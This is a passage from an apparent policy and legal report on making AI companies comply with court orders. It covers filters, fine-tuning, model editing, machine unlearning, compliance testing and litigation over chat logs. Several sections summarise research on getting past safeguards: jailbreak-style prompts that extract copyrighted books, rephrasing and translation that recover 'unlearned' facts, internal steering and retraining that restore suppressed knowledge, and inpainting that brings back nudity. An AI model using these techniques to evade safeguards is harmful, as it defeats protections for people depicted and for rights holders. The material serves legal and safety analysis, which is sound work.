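The difficulty is that the government would have to prove an imminent catastrophe. By Anthropic's account, the June evidence came nowhere near that, so Fable 5 would presumably have stayed online. Most faults described so far, from photographs altered to undress people to dangerous replies to suicidal teenagers, would not meet that standard either. The standard may be sensible for taking away a model that hundreds of millions of people use, but it seems much too high for an order to add one filter. A law could set a lower standard for the smaller intervention.

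### The case against relying on regulators

The most common complaint about regulators is delay, and the record supports it. The Garante fined OpenAI 19 months after blocking ChatGPT, and a Rome court annulled the fine 16 months later. The Commission opened its first Digital Services Act case against X in December 2023 and fined the company €120 million two years later, over matters such as its paid verification badges. But courts are also slow once a case goes beyond a preliminary order, and regulators obtained some product changes within weeks, long before any final decision. The Rome annulment cancelled the fine and an information campaign, but did not require OpenAI to remove its privacy notice or objection form.

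A more serious problem is that a regulator can reverse its own decisions for political reasons. In December 2024 the FTC barred Rytr, which sold an AI writing tool, from offering a service that generated customer reviews. A year later, under a new administration, the agency set the order aside, saying it unduly burdened AI innovation. A private claimant who has won an injunction does not have to give it up when the government changes, but may agree to do so for payment, as GEMA might by granting OpenAI a licence.

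Regulators often have little explicit power to stop a deployed system. Perez surveyed forty AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements about stopping a system in only seven. Without a clear power, an official has to use one from another field, such as export control or data protection, which may not suit the fault. The June directive, for example, concerned foreigners, although the government was worried about a technique that Americans could use just as well. Clearer statutes would help more than doing without regulators, since judges also need a legal basis for their orders.

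Regulators often settle before anyone has tested their evidence. Everalbum and Rite Aid agreed to their orders without a trial, and Rite Aid disputed the allegations. The Garante kept OpenAI and Luka out of Italy until they accepted its terms, which gave them strong reasons to accept whether or not the law required those terms. A regulator can therefore obtain a fix just as easily when it is mistaken. Companies can appeal, and the Rome judgment shows that they sometimes win, but few would leave a product offline for three years to do so.

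The Cross-Border Data Forum page criticises the lack of lasting decisions on generative AI in Europe, but argues that OpenAI would not have made its changes in Italy voluntarily. Both points seem right. An informal bargain can quickly improve one company's product, but its competitors learn little from it about what the law requires of them.

### Where private suits filled a gap

Some claimants had no regulator to turn to instead of suing. The EU's privacy law protects living people, not organizations, so neither Campact nor a publishing company could have used the tool that the Garante demanded from OpenAI for correcting personal data. Copyright holders such as GEMA also usually have to enforce their rights themselves.

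Even a regulator with authority might not use it. In April 2024 the privacy group noyb complained to the Austrian authority about false personal data in ChatGPT's answers. Almost two years later, the Cross-Border Data Forum page cited no final European decision on ChatGPT apart from the Garante's. The Hamburg court, by contrast, issued its order 48 days after Grok's false post about Campact. In January 2025 three advocacy groups sent the FTC a 67-page complaint about Replika, but Luka was not among the seven companies the agency questioned about companion chatbots that September.

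National borders also limit regulators' orders. Italy's Garante asked OpenAI for an age check in April 2023, more than two years before Adam Raine's parents asked a Californian court for one. The Garante saw the danger early, but its order did not protect Adam, a teenager in California.

Public and private cases overlapped most over minors' use of companion chatbots. Texas, for example, began investigating Character.AI in the same month that two Texas families sued it. The overlap may have added to the pressure on the company, but it also makes the effects of the two cases hard to separate.

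## Experiments on whether a model can be made to obey

OpenAI told the Munich court that it could not remove particular song lyrics from a trained model, and xAI told the Amsterdam judge that nobody could prevent every forbidden image. Researchers can test such claims by changing a model and counting how often it still produces the forbidden output. Academics usually work with fairly small models that anyone can download, since only OpenAI can alter the weights behind ChatGPT. Their results are good evidence of which methods still let some forbidden output through, but weaker evidence of how often a commercial product fails.

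### Instructions and filters

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it uses the text so far, including the system prompt, to calculate a probability for every possible next token. If a company adds the line "Campact does not receive state funding" to the system prompt, words that contradict it become less probable. The model's weights stay the same, and other text in the conversation can override the instruction. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) describes such instructions as generally imprecise.

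Engineers can add a line to the system prompt within minutes, so this is an obvious response to an order about one false statement, but it may not work for thousands of them. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) tried to make a small model answer as if it had never learned about certain invented authors. Two of their methods did not change the model's weights. One placed sample questions and a deliberately wrong answer in the prompt, and the other added a string of numbers that steered the model away from the facts. Both scored close to zero once the list of authors grew. Neither method is an ordinary written instruction, so the result only suggests that system prompts might fail in the same way.

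An output filter checks the request, the draft answer or both, estimates how likely the material is to be forbidden, and blocks anything above a chosen threshold. With a lower threshold, the filter catches more forbidden material but also refuses more lawful requests. A filter can detect song lyrics by comparing the draft with a stored text, but to detect a character such as Spider-Man, it must have learned what he looks like. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company could therefore remove him from the image generator and still have a representation of him elsewhere in the product.

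Commercial safeguards differ considerably in strength. In January 2026, Ahmed and colleagues reported extracting long, nearly exact passages of books from commercial chatbots. According to Lemley and Cooper's *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026), Ahmed's team needed prompts designed to defeat safeguards for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1, but not for Gemini 2.5 Pro or Grok 3. These models are now old, but the comparison still suggests that a company can be right that perfect prevention is impossible and yet do much less than its competitors.

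### Training a different response

To fine-tune a model, engineers pair problem requests with good answers, or rank several answers from better to worse. Training on these examples makes the better answers more likely, and the engineers then test the model on requests that weren't used in training. Because fine-tuning changes the model's responses to many similar requests, it is better suited to correcting a disposition, such as a tendency to encourage self-harm, than to removing a single sentence.

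The GPT-5 update that improved ChatGPT's answers about suicide also changed other behaviour. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October versions on deliberately difficult conversations. The scores below are the share of acceptable answers.

| Subject | August | October |
|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |
| Emotional reliance on the chatbot | 50.7% | 97.6% |
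| Intent to self-harm | 87.4% | 93.3% |
| Extremism | 93.3% | 92.5% |

On mental health, the failure rate fell from 72.7 to 7.4 percent, a drop of about 90 percent. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations* estimates a smaller drop, 65 percent, in real conversations. Human experts who reviewed difficult conversations found 39 percent fewer undesired answers than with an earlier model. These measurements used different conversations and evaluators. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 System Card* reports that the company's prepared tests are typically very long conversations that already contain bad answers from older models. A judge who saw only the first comparison could easily overestimate how much ChatGPT had improved for its users.

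The slight decline on extremism may be chance, but it shows why engineers have to retest subjects they did not mean to change. Fine-tuning and other safeguards need not make a product noticeably worse in ordinary use. In 2026 OpenAI tested "safety summaries", which help ChatGPT recognise a risk that becomes clear only over time, and found everyday answers broadly comparable with and without them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, however, that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

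### Editing a single fact

Model editing tries to change one association, such as the link between a company's name and an accusation. In ROME, a method from 2022, researchers first disturb the model's internal calculations and see which parts they must restore to recover the original answer, which indicates where the model retrieves the fact. They then compute a small change to the weights there so that the name leads to a different answer, while trying to leave other names unaffected.

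Editing can remove a specific falsehood only if it is stored in the model's weights, and many falsehoods are not. Google's software composed the accusation against the Munich publishers while summarising web pages, so there may have been no stored claim to edit. Even after a successful edit, the model can repeat the accusation if a user or a search result reintroduces it. Bogen and colleagues describe the same problem for unlearning. They also warn that suppressing one piece of information can unintentionally affect other answers, and that nobody can necessarily predict which ones.

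### Making a model forget

Machine unlearning usually starts with two collections of text, one to forget and one to retain. The oldest approach reverses ordinary training by adjusting the weights to make the text to be forgotten less probable. Newer methods train the model to make "I don't know" more probable than the true answer, or lower the probability of that answer more gently. Most also train on the text to be retained, to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities.

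Researchers often test unlearning with a benchmark called TOFU, which contains 20 questions about each of 200 invented authors. Because these authors do not exist, a model can learn about them only in the experiment. Gupta and colleagues tried four methods that change a model's weights to make it forget two of the authors. By the standard measure, the model then behaved much like one that had never learned about them. But when a second model kept rephrasing the questions to get around the training, it recovered some of the information in roughly three quarters or more of its attempts, nearly as often as from a model that had unlearned nothing. The exact rate is uncertain because the automatic judge used to identify recoveries agreed with a human check in only seven of ten cases.

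Translation can also defeat unlearning. In *Multilingual Unlearning in LLMs*, Xiang, Ohrimenko and colleagues (2026) taught the TOFU facts to two models in one language, trained them to answer "I don't know" in the same or another language, and then questioned them in five languages. One of the models, Qwen2.5-7B, learned the facts in German and scored 90 on German questions about the authors it would later be trained to forget.

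| Language used for unlearning | Score on German questions afterwards |
|---|---|
| German | 4 |
| English | 49 |
| Russian | 80 |
| Turkish | 82 |
| Chinese | 87 |

An engineer who used English questions to make a model unlearn a German song might therefore leave much of it in place. Unlearning can also fail when the same language is written in a different script. In *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* (2026), a model that had unlearned facts in English passed the test in English, Spanish, Italian and Hindi written in Latin letters, but failed in Hindi's own script. *Knowledge Beyond Language* (2026) tested eight starting languages and found that, for each one, some facts had become inaccessible in that language but remained accessible in another.

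Gupta and colleagues seem to contradict this, since their model leaked only about 3 percent of the information when they simply translated the questions. But the results of Xiang and colleagues suggest an explanation. After learning the facts in English, their Qwen model scored only 10 to 15 in the other languages even before unlearning. A model that could never answer in German will also fail to do so after unlearning. A commercial model may have read about a famous song or scandal in many languages, so it would probably leak more than 3 percent.

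The evidence also suggests that unlearning mostly hides information. Xiang and colleagues found that it mainly changed the later stages of the calculation, where the model turns its internal representation into words. They recovered 50 percent of the suppressed knowledge in Qwen and 90 percent in Google's Gemma by adding a single correction to the models' internal values while they were answering. Anyone who has downloaded a model's weights can do this, though an ordinary ChatGPT user cannot.

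Later training can undo the fix as well. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) reports that when models were retrained on the forgotten material, those treated with three common methods recovered it rapidly. The paper's own method resisted longer, though less well than a model that had never seen the material. This test is harsh, because a company would not normally teach its model the forbidden text again. But *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, reports that small auxiliary datasets can also bring forgotten knowledge back. A routine update could therefore reverse a fix by accident. The survey also cites a comparison that concluded unlearning is not meaningfully more robust than safety fine-tuning.

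Methods that make a model forget more thoroughly also tend to damage knowledge it should keep. In tests on books and news articles reported in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026), versions of the oldest method erased almost all of the knowledge the models were supposed to retain. On the books, a gentler method preserved more of that knowledge, but the model still scored 54.4 out of 100 for word-for-word recall of the text it was meant to forget. The paper proposes its own method, which did better, so its choice of methods for comparison deserves some caution. The cyber-defence survey describes a subtler loss, in which words from the forgotten material can spoil answers to harmless questions that contain them. For example, a model made to unlearn a song's lyrics might give a nonsensical answer when asked for the song's release date.

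Copyright law can also protect more than exact words. Scharrenberg and Sun (2026), in *Probing Stylistic Appropriation using Large Language Models*, trained small models on translated historical Dutch literature and then made them unlearn it. Similarity to the books fell substantially, but traces of the style remained. These traces may not all be copying, because some of the similarity existed before the models were trained on the books, and a language model judged it.

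### Training without the material

Because training a new model without the disputed material is expensive, some methods divide the original training into parts so that engineers need to repeat only the affected part. Bogen and colleagues note that these methods usually need preparation before the original training, so they do not help with most existing models. A company could also resume from a copy of the model saved before training on that material, if it had kept one.

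Retraining a model without a long text should be extremely effective at preventing it from reproducing that text exactly. Lemley and Cooper describe experiments on sequels published after a model was trained, which it could not have memorised. The probability that the model would produce a given passage from such a book ranged from about 10⁻²⁷ to 10⁻¹⁶. The practical difficulty is finding every copy to remove from the training data, since a well-known song may appear on thousands of web pages, and repetition makes memorisation more likely.

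Retraining works less well for ideas and characters. CommonCanvas, an image generator trained without unlicensed copyrighted pictures of Mickey Mouse, can still draw him because some personal photographs in its training data include him. Engineers could remove those photographs too, but broader removals would eventually take out harmless material. Removing every picture of a spider, a comic book or a person in red and blue might keep Spider-Man out of a model, but would also make it much less useful.

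### What a nudity filter would have to know

The Amsterdam ban on undressing images applies depending on where the person shown lives and whether they consented. An image filter can estimate how much clothing a person is wearing, but the picture alone does not establish whether that person consented.

Even deciding whether the picture shows a real person is difficult. In *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI*, Mai, Heine and colleagues (2026) examined this problem for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks. They explain that an image of an adult falls under the laws on non-consensual intimate imagery only if it depicts an identifiable person, but official guidance does not specify how close the resemblance must be. Software can score how similar two faces are. In a study they cite, researchers used such scores to match artificial faces to real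 people in the training data, but human reviewers found that some matches contained no visible face and disagreed about others. People may also recognise somebody by a tattoo or a skin mark, and it is unclear whether anyone has studied those features in AI-made pictures.

A filter that blocks pictures of famous people would help less than it once might have, because it would not protect private individuals such as classmates. One study of 4chan users found that non-celebrities made up 55.8 percent of the targets of AI undressing, compared with 4.7 percent in earlier studies.

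The filter also has to judge age. Mai and colleagues define a child as anyone under eighteen, as the law commonly does, and some laws cover entirely invented children. An invented person has no date of birth, so the filter has to go by apparent age. A picture that could show either a 17-year-old or a 19-year-old would presumably be hard for the filter to classify, as it would be for a person. Researchers also have trouble measuring the filter's mistakes, because they cannot lawfully work with most real abuse images. They substitute material such as adult nudity, and nobody knows how well the results carry over. England and Wales created a legal defence for approved testers in 2026, but it is not yet in operation.

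Companies could instead try to block the act of undressing, but it relies on inpainting, a standard photo-editing technique that replaces a selected part of a picture. People also use it for harmless edits, such as removing a stranger from a holiday photograph. Mai and colleagues cite research in which inpainting brought back nudity that a model had apparently unlearned. They also cite an audit of 155 face-swapping services, 70 percent of which complied with requests to put a face on a nude body. The other 30 percent had some safeguard that made them refuse, so many of these companies could do more even without a perfect detector.

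A company can avoid most of these judgments by refusing every request to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph. Some consenting adults and artists would lose a lawful use, but the software would no longer need information about who had consented.

### Matching the change to the order

The table sets out which changes look most promising for four kinds of order.

| What the order forbids | Most promising change | Main remaining weakness |
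|---|---|---|
| A named falsehood | A filter on answers about the claimant, perhaps with a line in the system prompt | New wording, or a web page that repeats the claim |
| The text of a song | A text-matching filter, or retraining if the order covers the weights | Altered passages, or the cost of a new model |
| Non-consensual nudity | Refusing to undress anyone in an uploaded photograph | Indirect requests, and the loss of lawful uses |
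| Encouraging self-harm | Fine-tuning, with a filter for the most dangerous answers | Long or unusual conversations |

Unlearning is not the first choice for any of them, though it might help as an additional layer. A filter is usually easier to update, and only retraining gives much assurance that a text has been removed from the model.

### One breach a day

Suppose that a chatbot receives 10 million requests a day and that one in 10,000, or 1,000 a day, seeks a forbidden output. A filter that misses 0.1 percent of these lets one through each day. If it also wrongly blocks 0.5 percent of the other 9,999,000 requests, it refuses about 50,000 lawful ones. Only about one refusal in 51 is correct, even though both error rates are low.

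The assumed rarity is realistic for some problems. OpenAI estimates that one in 10,000 ChatGPT messages, the same rate as assumed here, shows possible signs of psychosis or mania. The assumed error rates are more arbitrary, and a company can usually lower one and raise the other by moving the threshold.

| Forbidden requests missed | Lawful requests blocked | Expected breaches a day | Lawful requests refused a day | Days without a breach |
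|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.1% | 10 | 10,000 | Almost none |
| 0.1% | 0.5% | 1 | 50,000 | 37% |
| 0.01% | 3% | 0.1 | 300,000 | 90% |

The last column assumes that misses occur independently. If misses average one a day, the chance of a day with none is e⁻¹, or about 37 percent. But misses tend to cluster, because a user who finds a way past the filter can share it with thousands of others.

If somebody proved every breach of an absolute ban with the Amsterdam terms, the company with the middle filter would owe €100,000 on about 63 percent of days and reach the €10 million cap after roughly 158 days. For a 95 percent chance of a year without a breach, it would need a filter that missed only about one forbidden request in 7 million. The company would have good reason to choose the strictest filter and refuse 300,000 lawful requests a day, or to switch the feature off.

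If the court instead ordered the company to take effective measures, the company might well comply by using the middle filter. The parties would then dispute whether a competent company could do better at a reasonable cost. Bogen and colleagues favour something like this, and urge judges and policymakers to set reasonable expectations for what best efforts can achieve. The drawback is that the person in the one image that gets through each day would have to prove that the filter was inadequate.

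An absolute ban therefore seems reasonable where the company can withdraw the feature without much loss, as with a tool that digitally undresses people in photographs. It makes less sense for dangerous advice, because the only way to guarantee that a chatbot never gives any is to switch it off.

### Whether the weights are a copy

The Munich court in GEMA's case treated the memorised lyrics inside the model as copies, while the English court in Getty's case held that an image model was not itself a copy.

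Part of the disagreement comes from how models store text. A model can assign such high probabilities to a book's words, in order, that it reproduces them, even though it does not contain the book as a file. Lemley and Cooper report that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B generated nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel from a short piece of its opening, matching the original by 99.2 percent on simple measures. The same procedure failed on *Sandman Slim*, a novel that Meta had also used in training. A court therefore cannot decide the question for all books at once, even for a single model.

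Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find that a model contains a copy of a work only where the work is easy to extract. They think *Harry Potter* would probably meet that test and *Sandman Slim* would not. A book that the model produces once in a thousand attempts is harder to classify. Lemley has represented AI companies in some of the copyright cases the article discusses, though he had no clients by July 2026. He and Cooper accept that some models contain infringing copies, so their conclusion does not simply favour those companies.

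If a model's weights are a copy of a work, each further copy of the model infringes too, which is especially serious for companies that publish their weights for anyone to download. A court could also order a company to destroy its model. Lemley and Cooper see good reasons not to do so, but they also doubt that a company could completely remove a work and keep the rest of the model intact.

In the United States, a good filter might help a company defend the model itself, whereas in Munich it would satisfy only the ban on outputs. US copyright law ignores trivial copying, and Lemley and Cooper suggest that a court could treat a memorised work as trivial if safeguards make it very hard to extract. No court has yet decided such a case.

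A similar question arises for abuse images. Official guidance in Britain and the United States treats data that can be converted into an image like the image itself, mainly so that offenders cannot escape liability by compressing their files. Mai and colleagues ask whether a model's weights could count as such data. Unlike a zip file, a model seldom reproduces an exact picture. In one experiment, researchers recovered only 109 near-copies from the 350,000 pictures that appeared most often in an image model's training data. If the law did cover weights, possessing certain models could be a crime, and having a filter would not be a defence.

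### Whether a later fix cures unlawful training

In *Position: No Retroactive Cure for Infringement during Training*, Utsunomiya, Isonuma and colleagues (2026) argue that even a perfect fix doesn't undo past infringement. If a repaired model answered every request exactly like one that never saw the disputed work, the company would still have copied the work when it downloaded it and again when it trained on it. They compare the company to a thief who returns stolen property, which may reduce the punishment but doesn't undo the theft. The company may also have broken a licence or a website's terms when it collected the data. They argue that courts should be able to take away the resulting profit and sometimes the model, as the FTC did with Everalbum.

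The point about timing is sound, but the argument holds only if training without permission infringes copyright. Lemley and Cooper report that American courts have so far held that training generative models is fair use, although only trial courts have ruled. Japan broadly permits copying for data analysis, and the EU permits it under conditions. Where the law allowed the training, there is no earlier copyright infringement to cure.

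Utsunomiya and colleagues also argue that repaired weights remain an infringing copy because somebody could still recover the work by technical means. That fits the experiments in which suppressed knowledge came back, but it fits poorly with their own ideal repair, in which the model answers every request like one that had never seen the book. Nobody could extract the book from such a model by asking, so the claim would depend on recovering it in some other way, such as by altering the weights.

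The argument is strongest against a company that cites a new filter as a reason not to pay for past copying. It is a much weaker reason to refuse the filter, because an injunction governs future conduct. It also has little bearing on most of the harms in these disputes, such as a chatbot libeling Campact or encouraging a teenager to commit suicide. Those harms come from the chatbot's answers, so a fix that changes the answers prevents them.

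## Checking compliance and enforcing an order that is broken

The calculations about filters and daily penalties depend on somebody finding and proving each breach. Judges do not monitor a product after giving judgment, so a claimant who wins an order needs a way to test whether the company obeys it, and evidence strong enough to make the company pay if it doesn't.

### Who can check, and what they can see

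The claimant is usually the first to check, by using the product like any other customer. This costs little, and a single forbidden answer can prove a breach of an absolute ban, as Offlimits' test of Grok in March suggests. But the claimant sees only the answers to its own requests, so it cannot tell whether a refusal comes from a good filter or from a rule that blocks the exact wording of its last complaint. A company could also recognise the claimant's account and apply stricter filtering to it. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software detected emissions tests and cut pollution only during them. There is no public evidence that an AI company has done this to a claimant, but a careful tester would still use new accounts and new wording.

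The company knows far more than outsiders do about whether it has complied, so courts and regulators often make it report on itself. The Amsterdam order requires reports by letter to Offlimits, and the FTC has demanded sworn statements that a company has deleted its models. An oath makes lying riskier, but a company can leave out bad news without writing anything false. In 2024 Apple filed a notice explaining how it was complying with an injunction won by the games company Epic. The judge later made Apple hand over internal documents and found that it had tried to mislead the court.

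A judge can also appoint an expert to test the product once, or a monitor to supervise the company for years. The closest precedent for software is the 2002 judgment that settled the US government's antitrust case against Microsoft. It set up a committee of three software experts who worked on site at Microsoft's expense and could read its source code and question its staff. But the experts could not testify and nobody could use their findings in court, so the government would have needed other evidence to prove a breach. The Amsterdam order against xAI does not provide for a monitor.

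Embedded evaluators are the newest kind of checker. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, had access similar to an employee's. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can insist on narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have weaker rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

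These evaluators may see more than any claimant will, but their job is not to check compliance with court orders. A safety report might reasonably redact details, such as how a filter works, that a claimant has to prove. The arrangements also depend on the companies' consent. Perez proposes giving regulators and independent evaluators an enforceable right to the evidence they need to decide whether to stop a system.

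There is a good technical case for such a right. Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that typing requests and reading answers is too weak a check. An auditor with access to the weights can calculate, rather than guess, which changes to a request make a forbidden answer more likely. The auditor can also retrain the model briefly to see whether a suppressed ability returns, as forgotten facts did in some of the unlearning experiments.

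Inside access can also mislead, because the weights do not include the output filter. A tester who has only the weights may extract a song that no customer could get from the finished product. If an order bans outputs, it makes more sense to test the product as users receive it and to use inside access to decide where to look. The Munich order bans lyrics in the weights, so outside testing could prove that it had been broken but could not prove that it had been followed.

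| Checker | What they can see | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant | Answers to their own requests | No view of filters, logs or weights |
| Company | Everything | A reason to leave out bad news |
| Court expert or monitor | Whatever the judge makes the company show | Cost, and disputes over scope |
| Regulator | Documents, and sometimes source code | Chooses its own cases |
| Embedded evaluator | Much of what employees see | Access and publication depend on an agreement with the company |

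### What 20 million conversations showed

Logs are stored records of what users asked and what the chatbot answered. Unlike tests, they show what real people received. The largest known attempt to use them in court comes from the lawsuit the New York Times filed against OpenAI in December 2023. Other news publishers later joined with their own suits. The publishers allege that ChatGPT reproduces their articles, and they wanted logs to find out how often.

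OpenAI offered to search a sample of 20 million conversations and hand over only those that involved the publishers. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang rejected the offer and ordered the company to produce the whole sample, according to ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation*. The company had to remove identifying details first. OpenAI (2025) objected that this would be "one of the largest transfers of private personal information ever ordered" by a federal trial court. Judge Sidney Stein upheld the orders on 5 January 2026, as National Law Review's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026) reports.

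OpenAI's expert found 24 word-for-word copies in the 20 million conversations, a rate of 0.00012 percent, according to OpenAI's *Defendants' Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The publishers' own experts reported rates between 0.000002 and 0.00011 percent. The lowest rate equals less than half a conversation in 20 million, so that expert must have counted differently or used a larger collection. The longest copied passages the memorandum mentions were 29 and 43 words long.

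These figures are not residual rates, because most people who use ChatGPT are not asking for newspaper articles, and so most of the 20 million conversations could hardly have produced a copy of one. If 2,000 of the users had asked for the text of an article, the 24 copies would mean that about 1.2 percent of relevant requests succeeded. If 200,000 had asked, the figure would be 0.012 percent. Nobody has published how many did ask. Even at the overall rate, a billion conversations would produce about 1,200 copies.

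The publishers also dispute the sample. In a July 2026 motion, the News Plaintiffs (2026) allege that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of conversations, replaced millions of the logs they had requested with others, and blacked out so much of the rest that it was unusable. They say OpenAI told the court it could not readily search its logs and training data, although it had already done so. According to the motion, this came out only when the court ordered a company witness to testify a second time, after at least fourteen motions and eleven hearings. The publishers asked the court to bar OpenAI from relying on the sample.

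These are one side's allegations, and there appears to have been no ruling on them by early December. OpenAI repeated the figure of 24 in a brief of 23 October, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If the publishers are right, that figure comes from a sample OpenAI had distorted. A claimant who wants to use logs to check compliance should therefore ask the judge to specify in the order which logs the company must keep and who draws the sample.

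In March Wang also ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million logs from before it installed a filter against copying protected text, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). The experts could use these logs to compare how often ChatGPT copied articles before and after a fix, a measurement missing from the dispute over Grok. The public may not learn the result, because the parties file much of their evidence under seal. Few claimants could afford such litigation, and European courts generally order much less disclosure than American ones.

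### How many tests are enough

A tester without logs has to generate their own evidence. Suppose that each relevant request has the same probability p of producing a forbidden answer. The probability that n independent requests produce none is

(1 − p)ⁿ

If p is so large that this falls below 5 percent, a run of n clean tests would be surprising, so the tester can rule such a rate out with 95 percent confidence. Setting the expression equal to 0.05 and solving for small p gives

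p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

By the statistical rule of three, a hundred refusals in a row rule out a failure rate above about 3 percent with 95 percent confidence, which is not very reassuring for a product with millions of users. To show at the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 requests without a failure, and more if any failures turn up.

| Rate to rule out | Tests needed if none fail | If one fails | If two fail |
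|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 470,000 | 630,000 |

Under an absolute ban, the claimant needs only one failure to show a breach. If the order instead requires effective measures or sets a maximum failure rate, one failure in 50 requests is not enough to show that the safeguards were poor. A model with a true failure rate of 1 in 1,000 would still fail at least once in about 5 percent of 50-request tests, so the claimant would need a larger test.

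The rule also assumes that the tests are independent, and they often aren't. OpenAI's expert asked its models about 710 randomly chosen articles and found no copying in more than 68,000 answers. If those answers were independent, they would rule out a copying rate above roughly 1 in 23,000 for requests of that kind. But the expert collected nearly 100 answers for each article, and a model that has not memorised an article will never recite it, however often it is asked. If we count articles instead of answers, the test shows only that at most about 0.4 percent of them are easy to extract. In a collection of a million articles, that could be up to about 4,200.

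Testers also have to judge the answers, and since nobody will read 300,000 of them, they use software, which makes mistakes. If it recognises only 80 percent of forbidden answers, the tester needs 375,000 clean results instead of 300,000. If it also wrongly flags one lawful answer in a thousand, people have to look through several hundred false alarms. That is manageable, but the parties would have to agree before the test on what counts as a failure, because afterwards each would have a reason to argue about every doubtful case.

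Random tests are weak evidence of what determined users can do. Suppose that one wording in a million gets past a filter. A tester who tries 300,000 wordings at random has about a 26 percent chance of finding one that works, but a user who reads it on a forum may succeed every time. OpenAI's expert also ran a hostile test, which used more than 9,400 requests to try to extract 19 articles and recovered 2.3 percent of their text on average. By OpenAI's account, the publishers' experts sent more than 250 million requests, and used some unreleased models and settings that ordinary ChatGPT users do not have. They extracted parts of fewer than 2.6 percent of the articles, and on average less than 4.4 percent of the text of each.

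OpenAI presents these results as proof that copying is rare even under attack. That may be fair in a newspaper's case, since few readers would go to such trouble for a fragment of an old article. Someone who wants a fake nude image of a classmate has a stronger motive and needs to succeed only once. A court assessing compliance with an order about such images should therefore give more weight to the hostile test than to the random one.

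### Why a clean result goes out of date

Companies often change their models, filters and system prompts, usually without announcing it, so the results of a test run in March may no longer hold in April. Companies also try out new versions on a fraction of their users, which means that two people who type the same request on the same day may be using different software.

Personalisation also makes compliance harder to test. Some chatbots draw on what a user told them in earlier conversations, and safeguards can weaken in long ones. A tester who mentions suicide from a new account may get a helpline number, while someone who has confided in the chatbot for months may get encouragement to go through with it. The suits over suicide mostly concern long exchanges of this kind, and a tester would need months to reproduce one faithfully.

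A company may also filter more strictly in a country whose courts have issued an order. Testing only from inside that country would then overstate compliance. The Amsterdam ban on undressing images protects people who live in the Netherlands even when the user is in another country, so a thorough tester would also have to test from other countries, using pictures of Dutch residents.

Testing the four ways of reaching Grok in five languages, with free and paid accounts, requires covering 40 combinations. Dividing 300,000 requests equally among them would give each 7,500, enough to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 2,500 in that combination. A fault confined to the Turkish version of the app could easily go undetected. A claimant would do better to run small tests every week, concentrating on whatever changed most recently. An order could help by requiring the company to announce relevant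 changes in advance.

### Tests that the law forbids

Nobody outside the authorities can simply test whether an image generator will produce child abuse images, because producing one is a crime even in a test. Mai and colleagues explain that the United States has no testing exemption at federal or state level. In Britain, section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 creates a "technology testing defence", which lets the government authorise approved organisations to test AI systems for this purpose. The section is formally in force, but the government is still working out how to operate it. The defence will also cover testing for intimate images of adults made without their consent.

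The second Amsterdam ban on xAI, which concerns child abuse images, is therefore very hard for either side to check. A company could at least test whether its filter rejects requests for such images, with the image generator disconnected so that no picture results. Its lawyers would have to confirm that the test is lawful where the company operates, and the test would not cover the filter on finished images.

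Evidence could instead come from images that offenders have already made. Some companies put an invisible watermark in every image their model generates, so police who find a marked image on a seized device can tell which model produced it. That would be strong proof of a breach, but it would come only after the harm was done. Research is mixed on whether people can remove the watermark by fine-tuning the model. A private claimant like Offlimits would also need the police to share what they found.

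Testing whether Grok will generate undressing images of adults raises a smaller problem. A decent tester asks a volunteer for permission before using their photograph, but the Amsterdam ban covers only people who have not given express consent, so xAI could argue that the resulting image does not violate the ban. A judge would probably reply that Grok could not have known about the permission. The claimant could avoid the argument by having the volunteer agree to the test but state in writing that they do not consent to xAI's making the image.

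### An order obeyed in form

A company can also follow the wording of an order while defeating its purpose. The leading American case on this concerns Apple's App Store, not AI. The Supreme Court is about to use it to decide how precise an injunction must be before a court can punish someone for breaking it.

Apple takes a commission of up to 30 percent when people buy digital goods inside an iPhone app. It used to bar developers from telling customers about cheaper ways to pay. Epic sued in 2020, and in 2021 a judge in California ordered Apple to stop prohibiting developers from including buttons, links or "other calls to action" that lead to payment outside the app. The injunction was 75 words long and did not mention commissions, according to the Federalist Society.

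The injunction took effect in January 2024, after Apple's appeals had failed. A later appeal ruling, attached to Apple's petition to the Supreme Court (Apple, 2026), describes how the company responded. Apple had considered one plan that charged nothing for outside purchases but restricted the links, and another that charged 27 percent but lifted most of the restrictions. It combined the 27 percent charge with the restrictions from the first plan. On a $10 purchase inside the app, a developer paid Apple $3. On the same purchase through a link, the developer paid Apple $2.70 plus more than 30 cents to process the payment, so offering the link made no financial sense.

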